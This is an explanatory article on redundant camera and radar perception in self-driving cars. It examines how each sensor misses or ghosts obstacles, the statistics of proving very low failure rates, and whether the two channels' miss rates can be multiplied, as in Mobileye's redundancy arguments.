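# Redundant radar and camera perception in self-driving cars, and the assumption that the two fail independently

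## What it means to miss an obstacle, and why cameras and radars miss different ones

A self-driving car's perception software locates the vehicles, people and objects around it so that the car can avoid them. Nearly all self-driving cars have cameras. Many also have radar, which detects objects by the radio waves they reflect, and some have lidar, which works similarly with laser pulses.

Suppose a self-driving car's camera system misses one obstacle in a thousand, and its radar system also misses one in a thousand. If the two fail independently, both miss the same obstacle one time in a million. A manufacturer aiming for something like one dangerous failure in a billion hours could then test each system against a much less strict target and multiply the results. But if both systems tend to miss the same obstacles, the joint miss rate can be as high as one in a thousand, in which case adding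 radar doesn't reduce the number of missed obstacles. A real car's joint miss rate lies between these two figures, depending on physics, software, and what people agree to count as a failure.

A *miss* (false negative) is a failure to report an obstacle that is there. A *ghost* (false positive) is a report of an obstacle that is not there. A *channel* is one type of sensor together with the software that turns that sensor's data alone into a list of obstacles.

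### How a camera channel finds an obstacle

*Sensing and Machine Learning for Automotive Perception* (Pandharipande, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) classes the camera as a passive sensor because it measures energy already in the surroundings. It therefore needs daylight, street lamps or the car's headlights. The camera produces a grid of coloured pixels many times a second. A neural network, trained on images in which people have marked the cars, cyclists and pedestrians, then outputs a box for each object it detects, with a class and a confidence score. The software drops boxes that score below a cut-off, and raising the cut-off reduces false detections but increases misses.

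The car also needs to know how far away the object is, and a flat image does not contain that directly. Two cameras side by side can recover distance by geometry, and so can one moving camera over several frames. From a single image, the network has to fall back on cues. van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, give formulas for the two likeliest ones. If the real height H of the object is known, its distance is

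Z = f · H / h

where f is the focal length of the camera in pixels and h is the height of the object in the image. If instead the camera sits at a known height Y above flat ground, the distance is

Z = f · Y / y

where y is how far below the horizon the object touches the road in the image.

Both formulas become more sensitive to pixel errors as distance increases. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 metres tall fills 30 pixels at 50 metres, and a one-pixel error changes the distance estimate by less than two metres. At 100 metres the car fills 15 pixels, and the same error changes the estimate by six or seven metres. *Rethinking Geometric Depth in Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2026) calls depth the dominant source of error in single-image detection, and adds that the size formula gives the distance to an object's front surface rather than its centre. *Generalizing Monocular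 3D Object Detection* (2025) cites an experiment with a similar result, in which replacing the true depth with the network's estimate reduced accuracy more than replacing the true image position with the estimated one.

Van Dijk and de Croon tested which cue a real network, MonoDepth, used to estimate distance by pasting cars into street scenes and varying their size and vertical position separately. Changing only the size had no effect on the estimated distance. When only the position changed, the network still gave a usable estimate, though it was slightly too far and had more scatter. Relying on vertical position makes the estimate depend on flat ground and a level camera, and MonoDepth corrected only partly when the camera pitched up or down.

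They also pasted in a fridge and a dog, neither of which had appeared in the training images. In their example, the network recognised a pasted car as an obstacle but treated the fridge and the dog as flat road. This was a single network from before 2019, and it estimated depth rather than listing objects, so the result doesn't tell us how often current systems miss obstacles. But it shows that a learned system can fail on something large, close and well lit.

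Other causes of camera failure include glare, low sun, condensation on the lens, raindrops and the loss of contrast in fog, all listed in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026). Darkness and mud on the lens also deprive the camera of light. Camera ghosts tend to come from things that resemble obstacles, such as a picture of a person on the back of a bus.

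### How a radar channel finds one

An automotive radar transmits its own signal, typically at 77 to 79 gigahertz, and records the echoes. Most transmit *chirps*, short bursts whose frequency rises steadily. An echo from 100 metres away returns after about two-thirds of a microsecond. By then the radar is transmitting at a higher frequency, and the difference between the outgoing and incoming frequencies gives the range. If the object is approaching or receding, the phase of the echo shifts slightly from one chirp to the next, which gives the object's speed along the line of sight, known as its Doppler speed. An echo from one side reaches one antenna in a row slightly before its neighbour, and that delay gives the angle. *RadarXFormer* (2026) describes how the software extracts each quantity with a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies. The transform runs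 along each chirp for range, across chirps for speed and across antennas for angle.

The radar produces a dense map of reflected energy, much of it noise. The software keeps the cells that stand out from their neighbours by a set margin, groups the remaining points into objects, and tracks those objects from one measurement to the next. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* that this threshold removes weak responses before any learned software can use them. If a pedestrian's echo falls below the margin, no later network can recover it.

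Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception*, gathered the known weaknesses of car radar from handbooks, test campaigns, owners' manuals and recorded drives. Pedestrians and two-wheelers have a much smaller *radar cross-section* (a measure of how strongly an object reflects radar) than cars. A car reflects best from directly behind, directly in front or side-on. A radar mounted too high can miss a flat trailer. Two cars side by side at nearly the same speed can merge into one detection, because their distance and speed match and only the coarse angle measurement separates them. Intense rain shortens the radar's range, while fog and dust have little or no effect.

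Radar ghosts have causes of their own. Kopp, Kellner and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Rule-Based Clutter Detection in Automotive Radar Data*, model three of them:

- reflections from the underside of a car or truck;
- signals that travel back and forth between the radar's own car and another object;
- signals that bounce off a mirror-like surface, often a guard rail or a concrete wall, and so appear to come from somewhere else.

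These false detections can occur in groups or recur at similar places in consecutive measurements, so waiting for a second measurement does not reliably remove them. Small metal objects also cause problems, and Scholtes and Eckstein mention drinks cans and manhole covers as examples.

According to a handbook that Scholtes and Eckstein cite, interference from other cars' radars should lower a radar's sensitivity, causing it to miss objects, but probably won't create ghosts. According to *SAFERad* (2025), however, interference can create false points, though their impossible Doppler speeds often make them identifiable.

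### Why older radars discarded stationary returns

The best-known radar miss, a stopped vehicle ahead, results from a design decision. If a car is travelling at 20 metres a second, everything stationary and straight ahead approaches it at 20 metres a second, whether it is a broken-down truck, a bridge or a manhole cover. For stationary objects off to one side, the closing speed falls with the cosine of their angle from the direction of travel. *RadarTrack* (2025) uses that relation to separate moving objects from stationary ones. A moving radar can therefore identify stationary returns quite well.

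Older radars could not measure an object's height because their antennas sat in a horizontal row, which gives an angle left or right but not up or down. A bridge the car would pass under and a truck it would hit both appeared as stationary returns in the direction of travel. Drivers pass far more bridges than trucks standing in the lane, so the car could not brake for every such return. According to Scholtes and Eckstein, the software therefore often neglected stationary returns, especially from objects that the radar had not previously tracked in motion. It continues to treat a car that brakes to a halt in front as an obstacle, but may never register one that was already standing when it came into range.

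The radar has then picked up the stopped truck, and the channel still misses it.

The owners' manuals that Scholtes and Eckstein examined reflect this. Volvo's listed slow or stationary vehicles as ones its adaptive cruise control could not detect. Tesla's warned about stationary vehicles, especially above 80 kilometres an hour when a car ahead moves out of the lane and exposes one. The filtering also did not eliminate false detections. Comma.ai searched recorded drives for emergency braking when the human driver had not also braked. Overhead structures triggered two of ten such events, a plastic container triggered one, and a metal plate triggered one. Ten events are too few to estimate a rate, but they show which mistakes the filter was meant to prevent.

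*TUM autonomous motorsport* (2022) describes the same filter in a driverless race car. The radar produced many ghosts and could return at most 64 detections per cycle, so its software kept only objects above a speed threshold. This is a sensible tradeoff on a closed track, but on a street, a filter that relies on Doppler alone would also discard a cyclist crossing at a right angle directly ahead. Doppler measures only motion towards or away from the radar, so the cyclist has the same Doppler speed as the road surface.

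Newer *imaging radar*, also sold as 4D radar, adds antennas in the vertical direction, so it measures elevation as well as range, horizontal angle and Doppler speed. In principle, this distinguishes the bridge from the truck and removes the main reason for the filter. But Wu and colleagues note that the returns remain sparse, that elevation accuracy depends on the size and calibration of the antenna array, and that reflections over several paths still produce false and missing detections. They also warn that a network trained on one radar may learn the quirks of that radar's processing, so results from one radar model may not carry over to another.

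Darkness, glare and fog hamper the camera but barely affect the radar, while a guard rail that fills a radar map with false points causes little trouble in a camera image. These differences are a good physical reason to pair the two sensors, but they only partly support multiplying their miss rates. Metal mostly makes the radar report objects that aren't there, rather than miss real ones. It causes misses mainly when the filters that engineers add to suppress false points also remove real obstacles.

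Some conditions also impair both sensors. Heavy rain blurs the camera image and weakens the radar echo. Dirt from the same stretch of road can coat both the camera lens and the radar's plastic cover. A distant pedestrian takes up only a few pixels in the image and reflects only a faint radar signal. A parked van hides a child from the camera and usually from the radar, although radio waves sometimes reach the child by bouncing off the road.

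### What counts as a miss

Suppose a camera channel drives for 100 hours and meets 1,000 obstacles, each in view for three seconds at 20 frames a second. That makes 60,000 frames with an obstacle in them. In 990 of the encounters the channel reports the obstacle in 59 frames and loses it in one. In the other ten it never reports the obstacle at all. Nine of those ten obstacles stood well off the road, where the car had no reason to react. One stood in the lane. (The numbers are invented, apart from the 59 frames out of 60, an example from Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*.)

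| What counts as a miss | Misses | Counted over | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The obstacle is absent from one frame | 1,590 | 60,000 frames | 2.65% |
| The obstacle is absent for the whole encounter | 10 | 1,000 encounters | 1% |
| The miss is safety-critical | 1 | 100 hours | 0.01 per hour |

A *safety-critical miss* is an error that makes a dangerous situation look safe to the car. Weast, writing for Intel, argues that only such errors should count as sensing failures, because nothing failed if the car would have behaved the same with perfect sensors. This is a reasonable definition of harm, but it is harder to use as a basis for testing because somebody has to decide which situations were dangerous. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) do not exclude apparently harmless frames, because fatal accidents with driver-assistance systems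 have begun in situations that a human would have thought safe.

Misses cluster because consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so the 60 frames are not 60 separate chances to detect an obstacle. If they were, the probability of missing it in all 60 would be the per-frame rate, 0.0265, raised to the 60th power, which is a decimal with 94 zeros after the point. In the example, it happened once in a hundred encounters. Gottschalk and colleagues assume, without measuring it, that frames are closely related while the car has moved less than a metre and mostly unrelated after ten. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car covers about 42 metres in three seconds, so on their assumption the 60 frames amount to perhaps four or five separate chances. If the cause of the misses is mud on the lens, or a type of object that the network never learned, the frames amount to only one chance.

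The miss rate of one channel, *p*, means little until its unit is clear, and the unit also matters when combining two channels. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 obstacles were in the car's path, about one an hour, and a radar channel, like the camera, misses 1% of obstacles, wherever they are. If the misses are independent, both channels miss one in 10,000 of the obstacles in the path, or one every 10,000 hours. Multiplying the two channels' rates of safety-critical misses per encounter, each one in 1,000, instead gives one in a million encounters, or one every 100,000 hours. This underestimates joint misses by a factor of ten, because each rate already includes the one-in-ten chance that an obstacle is in the path, and multiplying them counts that chance twice.

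### Two channels and what independence means

Channels are *redundant* when each can do the whole task, so either can take over if the other fails. Sensors are *complementary* when each supplies information the other lacks, as when a camera identifies a cyclist and a radar measures the distance. The same hardware can be used either way. In Weast's version of redundancy, the car could drive on cameras alone or on radar and lidar together. A radar cannot detect the colour of a traffic light, so a camera and a radar are redundant, at most, for finding obstacles.

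*Fusion* combines data from several sensors into one result. Early fusion combines raw data or *features*, the intermediate values inside a network, while late fusion combines finished detections. Wu and colleagues describe many early-fusion networks, in which radar data influence how the software interprets the image. Camera misses and radar misses can't be counted separately in such a network, so multiplying the two miss rates requires late fusion.

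Even a radar that works without help from the other sensors on the road may have depended on a camera in training. In one method from Wu and colleagues' review, a radar network learns to match the output of a vision network for the same scene, then works alone on the road. The review does not address whether the radar network also learns the camera's blind spots.

With late fusion, the car needs a rule for when its channels disagree. Under the *either-channel rule*, it treats an obstacle as real if at least one channel reports it, while the *both-channel rule* requires both channels to report it. Under a *two-of-three vote*, the car follows the majority of three channels. With the either-channel rule, the car misses an obstacle only if both channels miss it, so its miss rate is the product of their miss rates if they fail independently.

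Failures are *independent* when knowing that one channel has missed does not change the chance that the other misses. If each channel misses the obstacle in 100 of 10,000 encounters, p is 1%. The table shows one possible outcome, with the counts expected under independence in brackets.

| | Radar misses | Radar reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Camera misses** | 20 (1) | 80 (99) | 100 |
| **Camera reports** | 80 (99) | 9,820 (9,801) | 9,900 |
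| **Total** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The totals in the margins are the same in both cases, so only the top left cell distinguishes them, and testing each channel separately can't reveal the difference. If the channels fail independently, the camera has a 1% chance of missing an obstacle even when the radar misses it. With the counts in the table, the camera misses 20 of the 100 obstacles the radar misses, so that chance rises to 20%.

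The *dependence factor c* is the joint miss rate divided by the product of the separate miss rates, here 0.002 / (0.01 × 0.01) = 20. A value of 1 means independence. The *correlation ρ* is the ordinary Pearson correlation between two yes-or-no variables that record whether each channel failed. Gottschalk and colleagues use it, and in this table it is about 0.19. The two measures can give very different impressions of the same data. When both channels have the same miss rate,

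c = 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p

so a correlation of 0.19, which sounds mild, means a factor of 20 when p is one in a hundred and a factor of about 1,900 when p is one in ten thousand.

The two channels' failures can be dependent even when nothing links the devices. A *common cause* is one event, condition or design choice that makes both channels fail, such as bad weather. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 encounters took place in heavy rain, that each channel missed 20% of those, and that neither missed anything in the dry. Suppose also that the failures were *conditionally independent*, meaning independent once the conditions are fixed. Both channels would then miss 20% of 20% of the 500 encounters in rain, which is 20 joint misses. Across all 10,000 encounters, this gives the table above, with c at 20. A team testing only on dry days would have recorded no misses from either channel.

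## Why driving alone cannot show that misses are extremely rare

In the rain example, joint misses could be counted because 20 occurred in 10,000 encounters. A car that is ready for sale should fail dangerously so rarely that a test fleet could drive for years without recording a dangerous failure. Engineers then have to decide what a record with no failures shows about how rare they are.

### The target of one death in a billion hours

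In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, put the chance of a death in one hour of human driving at one in a million, or 10^-6. They assume that society will accept driverless cars only if that chance falls a thousandfold, to 10^-9 per hour. The target covers only accidents that the car causes, since no car can stop others from hitting it.

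The thousandfold improvement is a guess about public opinion. According to a footnote, aviation standards and the fatality rate of air bags inspired it, and 10^-9 is the chance that an aircraft's wing comes off in flight. The starting figure is also rounded. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research institute RAND, gives 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads in 2013. At 30 miles an hour, that is about one death in three million hours, so a car that met the target would be roughly 300 times safer than American traffic, not 1,000 times.

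The target also has to cover bad decisions by the planning software, so misses can use up only part of it.

### What hours without a failure prove

Suppose a car fails dangerously at a rate of r per hour, and one hour has no bearing on the next. The chance that it drives N hours without failing is

(1 − r)^N ≈ e^(−rN)

To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, a team needs a test so long that a car failing at rate r would pass it at most 5% of the time. That means e^(−rN) ≤ 0.05, which gives

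N ≥ ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r

To show a rate of 10^-9 per hour, the team needs three billion hours of driving without a failure. One car driving day and night would take about 340,000 years.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a smaller figure of one billion hours, or thirty billion miles. But a car whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would have a 37% chance of driving that long without a failure, so their figure is better read as an order of magnitude than as a threshold for passing.

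A Bayesian calculation gives the same answer unless the team has other evidence. If the team starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, then after N clean hours it should be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/N. It should also expect only a 50% chance that the next N hours will be clean.

If one failure occurs, the test has to be longer. The chance of seeing at most one failure is e^(−rN)(1 + rN), which falls to 5% when rN reaches 4.74, so the team needs 4.74 billion hours. With two failures it needs 6.3 billion. The team also has to choose the length of the test in advance. If it plans for three billion hours and extends the test to 4.74 billion when a failure occurs, a car whose failure rate is exactly at the limit gets two chances to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

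In practice the engineers would also repair whatever caused the failure. The hours before the repair then belong to a slightly different car.

### What a real fleet's mileage can support

Kalra and Paddock applied the same bound to a more modest goal, showing that a self-driving car kills no more people per mile than human drivers do. That takes 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires about 96 deaths. If the car is 20% safer than human drivers, a test needs 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it, or 215 billion if the car is only 5% safer.

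Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive these distances before putting the cars on sale. At the time, Google's fleet had 55 cars and had covered about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It adds about 50 million every quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that pace it can cover 275 million miles in under a year and a half, but it does so after release, with paying passengers. The 8.8 billion miles would take 44 years.

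If Waymo's cars average 25 miles an hour, which is an assumption, 271.3 million miles is about 10.9 million hours. Even if they had caused no deaths at all, the lowest rate that this distance could support with 95% confidence would be

3 / 10,900,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10^-7 per hour

or one death in about 3.6 million hours. This is some 280 times the target. The choice of speed hardly matters, since an average of 15 miles an hour would lower the figure only to 1.7 × 10^-7. To reach three billion hours at 25 miles an hour, the fleet would have to drive 75 billion miles, which would take it about 375 years at its present pace.

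The record also contains at least one death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died when another car hit him and drove off. This death probably does not count against a limit on accidents that the car causes, but it does count under Kalra and Paddock's benchmark, which includes every death on the road. If it was the only one in those 271.3 million miles, the bound becomes 4.74 divided by the distance, or 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles. That is higher than the human rate of 1.09, so the mileage cannot yet show that the cars match human drivers on deaths. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) notes that Waymo has too few miles to report fatal crashes separately. The company can already compare its injury crashes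 with those of human drivers because injuries are much more common.

Nor does a crash record count the misses that had no consequence.

### Why an update or a new city weakens old evidence

Adding up a fleet's miles makes sense only if the car and the roads stay the same. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that changing a single line of the planning code resets the count to zero, because nobody can know whether the change has introduced a new kind of failure. Most changes are harmless, but the target leaves very little room for error. Suppose an update adds a fault that causes one death in ten million hours. That rate is about a hundred times what the target allows, yet a million-hour test would record no deaths from the fault nine times out of ten.

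Moving to a new city has a similar effect. Suppose a car causes a death once in a billion hours on dry roads and once in a million hours in snow. No amount of driving in Phoenix would reveal the higher rate in snow. In a city where it snows during 1% of driving hours, the overall rate would be about eleven times the target.

Waymo reports that its cars were in 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in Austin and 0.86 in Los Angeles, although other drivers and street layout may account for some of the difference. The Atlanta fleet had covered only 8.6 million miles. At the same assumed speed, that distance alone could at best show that a rate is below about 9 × 10^-6 per hour. New kinds of road also bring new problems. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites.

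How much of the old evidence still applies after a software update is partly a matter of judgement. An engineer who knows that an update changed only the route display can reasonably keep counting the old miles, but that judgement depends on knowledge of the software, not just the mileage.

### Testing on recordings, and the price of labels

Perception software can be tested on recorded sensor data, unlike planning software, which needs live traffic because other drivers react to what the car does. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore propose testing perception offline. After an update, engineers can run the new version on the same recordings instead of sending the fleet out again. New cameras or radars would still require new recordings, and if engineers keep correcting the misses they find, the software may become fitted to those particular recordings.

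When software is tested on a recording, however, a miss cannot cause a crash, so someone has to mark where the obstacles were to find out what the software missed. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate how many labelled camera frames a direct test would require in Germany. They start from the 3,046 deaths on German roads in 2019, or 4.0 per billion kilometres, and multiply to get the number of frames.

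| Step | Low estimate | High estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance driven per death | 250 million km | 2.5 billion km | Official statistics; the tenfold higher figure is an assumption |
| One labelled frame every 10 metres, or every metre | 25 billion frames | 2.5 trillion | Assumption |
| Zero-failure bound, at 95% or 99.99% confidence | 75 billion | 23 trillion | Statistics: a factor of 3 or 9.2 |
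| Car 10 or 100 times safer than a human driver | 750 billion | 2,300 trillion | Assumption |
| Perception allowed a half or a tenth of the total risk | 1.5 trillion | 23,000 trillion | Assumption |

The high estimate for distance takes into account that many of the people killed did not cause the crash and that some crashes kill several people. They assume that labelling a frame takes between five minutes, at the 2019 minimum wage of 9.19 euros an hour, and 90 minutes, at 15 euros an hour. At their prices of 0.775 to 22.50 euros per frame, the total labelling cost is between 1.16 trillion and 518,000 trillion euros. (Their text gives 51,800 trillion for the upper figure, but their table and the multiplication both give 518,000 trillion.) Germany's GDP in 2019 was about 3.5 trillion euros.

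The high estimate of the number of frames is about 15,000 times the low one. The choice of confidence level accounts for a factor of three, and their own assumptions account for the remaining factor of 5,000. They say that several of these numbers need more research and public debate, so the low estimate is more useful. Even at the low estimate, labelling the frames would cost a third of Germany's annual output.

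Less demanding goals would require much less data. A car that only had to match human drivers would need a tenth as many frames, at a cost of about 116 billion euros. Gottschalk and colleagues add that counting injuries instead of deaths reduces the data by another factor of roughly a hundred, which lowers the cost to about one billion euros. A large company could afford that, but the test would show only that its perception software causes no more injuries than human drivers do. Automatic labelling would also lower the cost per frame, but someone would have to check that the labelling software doesn't miss the same obstacles as the software under test.

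They conclude only that direct evidence that rests on no assumptions is largely infeasible to obtain with present technology. They expect that automated cars could eventually drive better than people, but they do not treat that expectation as evidence.

### Shortcuts, and what earlier work on software found

Counting something more common than accidents can shorten the test. Developers often report *disengagements*, when a human safety driver has to take over. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that a team can keep this number low by driving on empty roads, and that the ratio of near-accidents to accidents may be different in the rare, difficult cases that matter most.

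A simulator can easily generate billions of miles, but "On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" argues that checking the simulator is as hard as checking the car. A simulator may accurately predict the accident rate of one version of the driving software and still fail for the next, if the new version occasionally makes a strange manoeuvre and the simulator doesn't model how human drivers would react. The same problem applies to perception. A simulated radar will produce ghosts from a guard rail only if somebody has modelled the rail's reflections, and a team can't model a cause of misses that it hasn't thought of.

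Software engineers faced this problem long before self-driving cars. Littlewood and Strigini wrote *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) because some safety-critical systems were required to have fewer than 10^-9 failures per hour, as they recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). The 1993 paper examines each available kind of evidence, including failure-free testing, models of a system's structure, and confidence in good engineering practice. Combining them supports stronger claims than any one does alone, but Littlewood and Strigini judged that even the combination could not support claims as strong as these requirements demand.

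They also considered *reliability growth models*, which project forward the fall in the failure rate as engineers find and fix faults. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) reached the same conclusion at NASA, that these models do not remove the need for excessive amounts of testing. A team that has seen failures fall to one in a million hours still has to assume, without data, that the trend will continue until the rate has fallen by another factor of a thousand.

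Both papers predate modern neural networks, but the problem they describe remains because the length of the test depends only on the failure rate a team wants to demonstrate. If the radar and camera channels failed independently, each would need a much shorter test. Butler and Finelli considered a similar approach in software, where separate teams write versions of the same program so that one can cover for another. They found that experiments cannot justify assuming that the versions fail independently when the failure rates have to be this low.

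## The case for separate channels whose miss rates multiply

The program versions that Butler and Finelli considered all read the same inputs, so an input that makes one fail can easily make another fail. A camera and a radar take in different signals, which different software interprets. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye based part of their 2017 safety argument on this difference. They claim that the two channels fail together rarely enough to keep the combined miss rate small, not that their failures are completely independent.

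### Three channels and a majority vote

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start with three channels that engineers develop separately, each based on a different technology, such as camera, radar or lidar. Each channel classifies the current situation as dangerous or not, and the car follows the majority. Because this two-of-three vote is about danger rather than individual obstacles, two channels can detect different things in the road and still both indicate that the car has to brake.

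Besides a safety-critical miss, the vote can produce a *safety-critical ghost*, which makes a safe situation look dangerous. A car that brakes hard at speed unnecessarily may be hit from behind. A large error in estimated distance or speed could cause either a miss or a ghost. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect this to be rare, because a car that drives comfortably usually stays well clear of the limits of safe distance.

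For every pair of channels they then assume that

P(both miss) ≤ c · P(first misses) · P(second misses)

and they call this *one-sided c-approximate independence*. In their definition, c is a ceiling on the dependence factor rather than its exact value. The condition is one-sided because it limits only how often the failures coincide. Channels whose failures coincide less often than chance would predict also satisfy it.

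Suppose each channel has a safety-critical miss with probability at most p in an hour of driving. The vote misses a danger only if at least two channels miss it. There are three possible pairs (camera and radar, camera and lidar, radar and lidar), and each pair misses together with probability at most cp². Adding them gives

P(the vote misses) ≤ 3cp²

The sum counts a danger three times if all three channels miss it, so the true probability may be lower, but a safety argument only needs an upper bound. The bound also requires no assumption about how often all three fail together. The same reasoning gives a bound of 3cp² for ghosts, so the probability of either error is at most 6cp².

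### How much testing the assumption saves

To meet the target of 10^-9 per hour, 6cp² has to be no larger than 10^-9, which means

p ≤ √(10^-9 / 6c)

If c is 1, each channel can have a safety-critical miss rate of about 1.3 × 10^-5 per hour, or one miss in 77,000 hours, and the same rate of ghosts. A team then needs about 230,000 hours without a failure under the 3/p rule, compared with three billion to test the whole system directly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give only the order of magnitude, 10^5 hours.

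| Ceiling on c | Highest allowed p per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 cars driving day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 × 10^-5 | 230,000 | 3 months |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^-6 | 2.3 million | 2.7 years |
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10^-7 | 23 million | 27 years |

These hours give 95% confidence in one error rate of one channel. To be 95% confident in all six rates at once (misses and ghosts for each of three channels), a team needs about 370,000 hours when c is 1. If the test cars carry all the sensors, the team can use the same recordings for every channel.

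The argument's main strength is that the amount of testing grows only with the square root of c. If c could be as high as 100, allowing for that would take ten times as much driving, but the total would still be about 1,300 times less than a direct test would take. The argument therefore doesn't require the failures to be fully independent.

This approach depends on the team choosing a high enough ceiling for c before the test. If the team tests each channel to 1.3 × 10^-5 assuming that c is 1, but c is really 100, the car can make dangerous errors at a rate of 10^-7 per hour, a hundred times the target, even though both channels in a pair passed their tests. At these miss rates, a c of 100 corresponds to a correlation ρ of only about 0.001.

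### The physical reasons for a small c

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that some pairs of sensors, such as camera and radar, make completely uncorrelated errors, because bad weather impairs the camera and metal objects confuse the radar. If fog hides a truck from the camera, the radar is no more likely than usual to miss it.

Camera and lidar are a harder case, because fog, heavy rain and snow affect both. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that the weather causes different errors. The camera may miss an object, while the lidar may report a ghost because particles in the air reflect its light. Their analysis treats misses and ghosts separately, so a common cause raises c only if it makes both channels commit the same error. This is a good point about the mathematics, but fog can also make the lidar miss an obstacle, because the droplets that cause ghosts keep some of the laser light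 from reaching the obstacle behind them.

These reasons are all qualitative, but the argument needs a fairly strict numerical limit on c. In the table row where c is 100 and p is 1.3 × 10^-6, the camera may miss the same danger in at most one of about 7,700 cases where the radar has a safety-critical miss. If one in a thousand of those radar misses happened in a cloudburst that also blinded the camera, that alone would push c to nearly 800. The physical differences between camera and radar make it very plausible that c is far below its maximum of 1/p, or about 770,000 here, but they don't show that it is below 100.

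Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that the car should slow down when conditions degrade a sensor. In heavy fog, for example, the lidar could report that driving fast or moving sideways would be dangerous. The car would then drive slowly, so an emergency stop for an object that isn't there would do little harm.

They make this point about ghosts, but it also applies to misses. Elsewhere in their paper, a car braking at 10 metres per second squared needs 45 metres to stop from 30 metres per second, and about 11 metres from half that speed. At the lower speed, the channels only have to find the obstacle at close range, where it fills more of the image and returns a stronger echo. Bad weather might therefore cause fewer dangerous joint misses than the sensors' performance at full speed would suggest.

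This only works if the channel can detect that something is wrong. Fog produces many stray reflections that the lidar can detect, but when a radar's filter discards a stationary truck, the radar's output gives no sign that anything is missing. The remark also lets one channel slow the car, although the vote requires two channels to declare a danger. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't explain how the two rules fit together.

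### True Redundancy

Mobileye's engineers later built a system with two channels instead of three. Amnon Shashua, the company's chief executive, defended the design in March 2018, a week after a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. He wrote in *When it comes to AV safety experience counts* that fusing the sensors is good for comfort but bad for safety, so the company was building separate systems.

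Mobileye calls the design True Redundancy. The company's *True Redundancy* describes one channel that uses only cameras and another that uses radar and lidar. Each builds a complete model of the car's surroundings, and Mobileye built two development cars to show that each channel could drive alone. In a finished car, the camera channel is the backbone and the other channel adds safety. *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) contrasts this design with the common practice of combining data from all the sensors into one model. Mobileye considers sensors used that way complementary, even when their fields of view overlap, because the model relies on all of them.

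A column on Smartlab reports that Shashua has described the combination as an OR gate, which would make it the either-channel rule. The chance of a joint miss would then be at most cp², with no factor of three. The column also points out that the car has only one planner, although Mobileye had earlier indicated that both systems could drive the car. A shared planner can respond wrongly to an obstacle that both channels have found, even though it doesn't make either channel miss one, so multiplying the miss rates accounts only for perception failures.

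In this design, radar shares a channel with lidar. Mobileye multiplies the cameras' miss rate by that channel's miss rate, so its figures don't directly apply to a car with only cameras and radar.

In Mobileye's 2020 editorial *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, Shashua set a minimum target of 50 million hours between failures, a thousand times better than human drivers. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year and have about six million accidents with injuries. At an average of 10 miles an hour, that is one such accident in roughly 50,000 hours. A fleet of 100,000 robotaxis, each driving five hours a day, would cover 500,000 hours daily. It would have an injury accident every day if the cars were ten times better than human drivers, and about one every three months if they were a thousand times better. This target differs from the 10^-9 in the 2017 paper because it counts injuries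 rather than deaths.

He compared the two channels to an iPhone and an Android phone in the same pocket. The chance that both crash at once is, in all likelihood, the product of their separate chances of crashing. That is reasonable for software bugs, since the phones run different software, but not for a single event that can disable both, such as falling into water.

According to Mobileye, a car that fuses its sensors early would need hundreds of millions of hours of validation data for each software update, while True Redundancy needs tens of thousands. The company shows no calculation for these figures, but they fit Shashua's target. Directly showing a rate of one failure in 50 million hours takes 150 million hours without a failure. With two channels and c equal to 1, each channel may fail once in about 7,000 hours, which takes about 21,000 hours to show.

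If c is 100, it takes 210,000 hours, which is no longer tens of thousands. Even 90,000 hours would allow a c of only about 18. So the advertised saving allows far less dependence than the 2017 paper's formula does. Mobileye also describes the alternative inconsistently, since its 2020 post compares the tens of thousands of hours with "millions" rather than hundreds of millions.

The saving applies again after every update. When engineers change the camera software, they only have to retest the camera channel, which they can do on recordings. Mobileye says in its safety methodology that it can draw on billions of miles of data from customers' driver-assistance systems. It also says there that dividing the channels by sensor type "increases" their independence, and then gives the chance of missing a critical object as the product of the separate chances. That product assumes c is 1, but more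 independence is only a reason to expect a smaller c.

### Failures per hour and failures per obstacle

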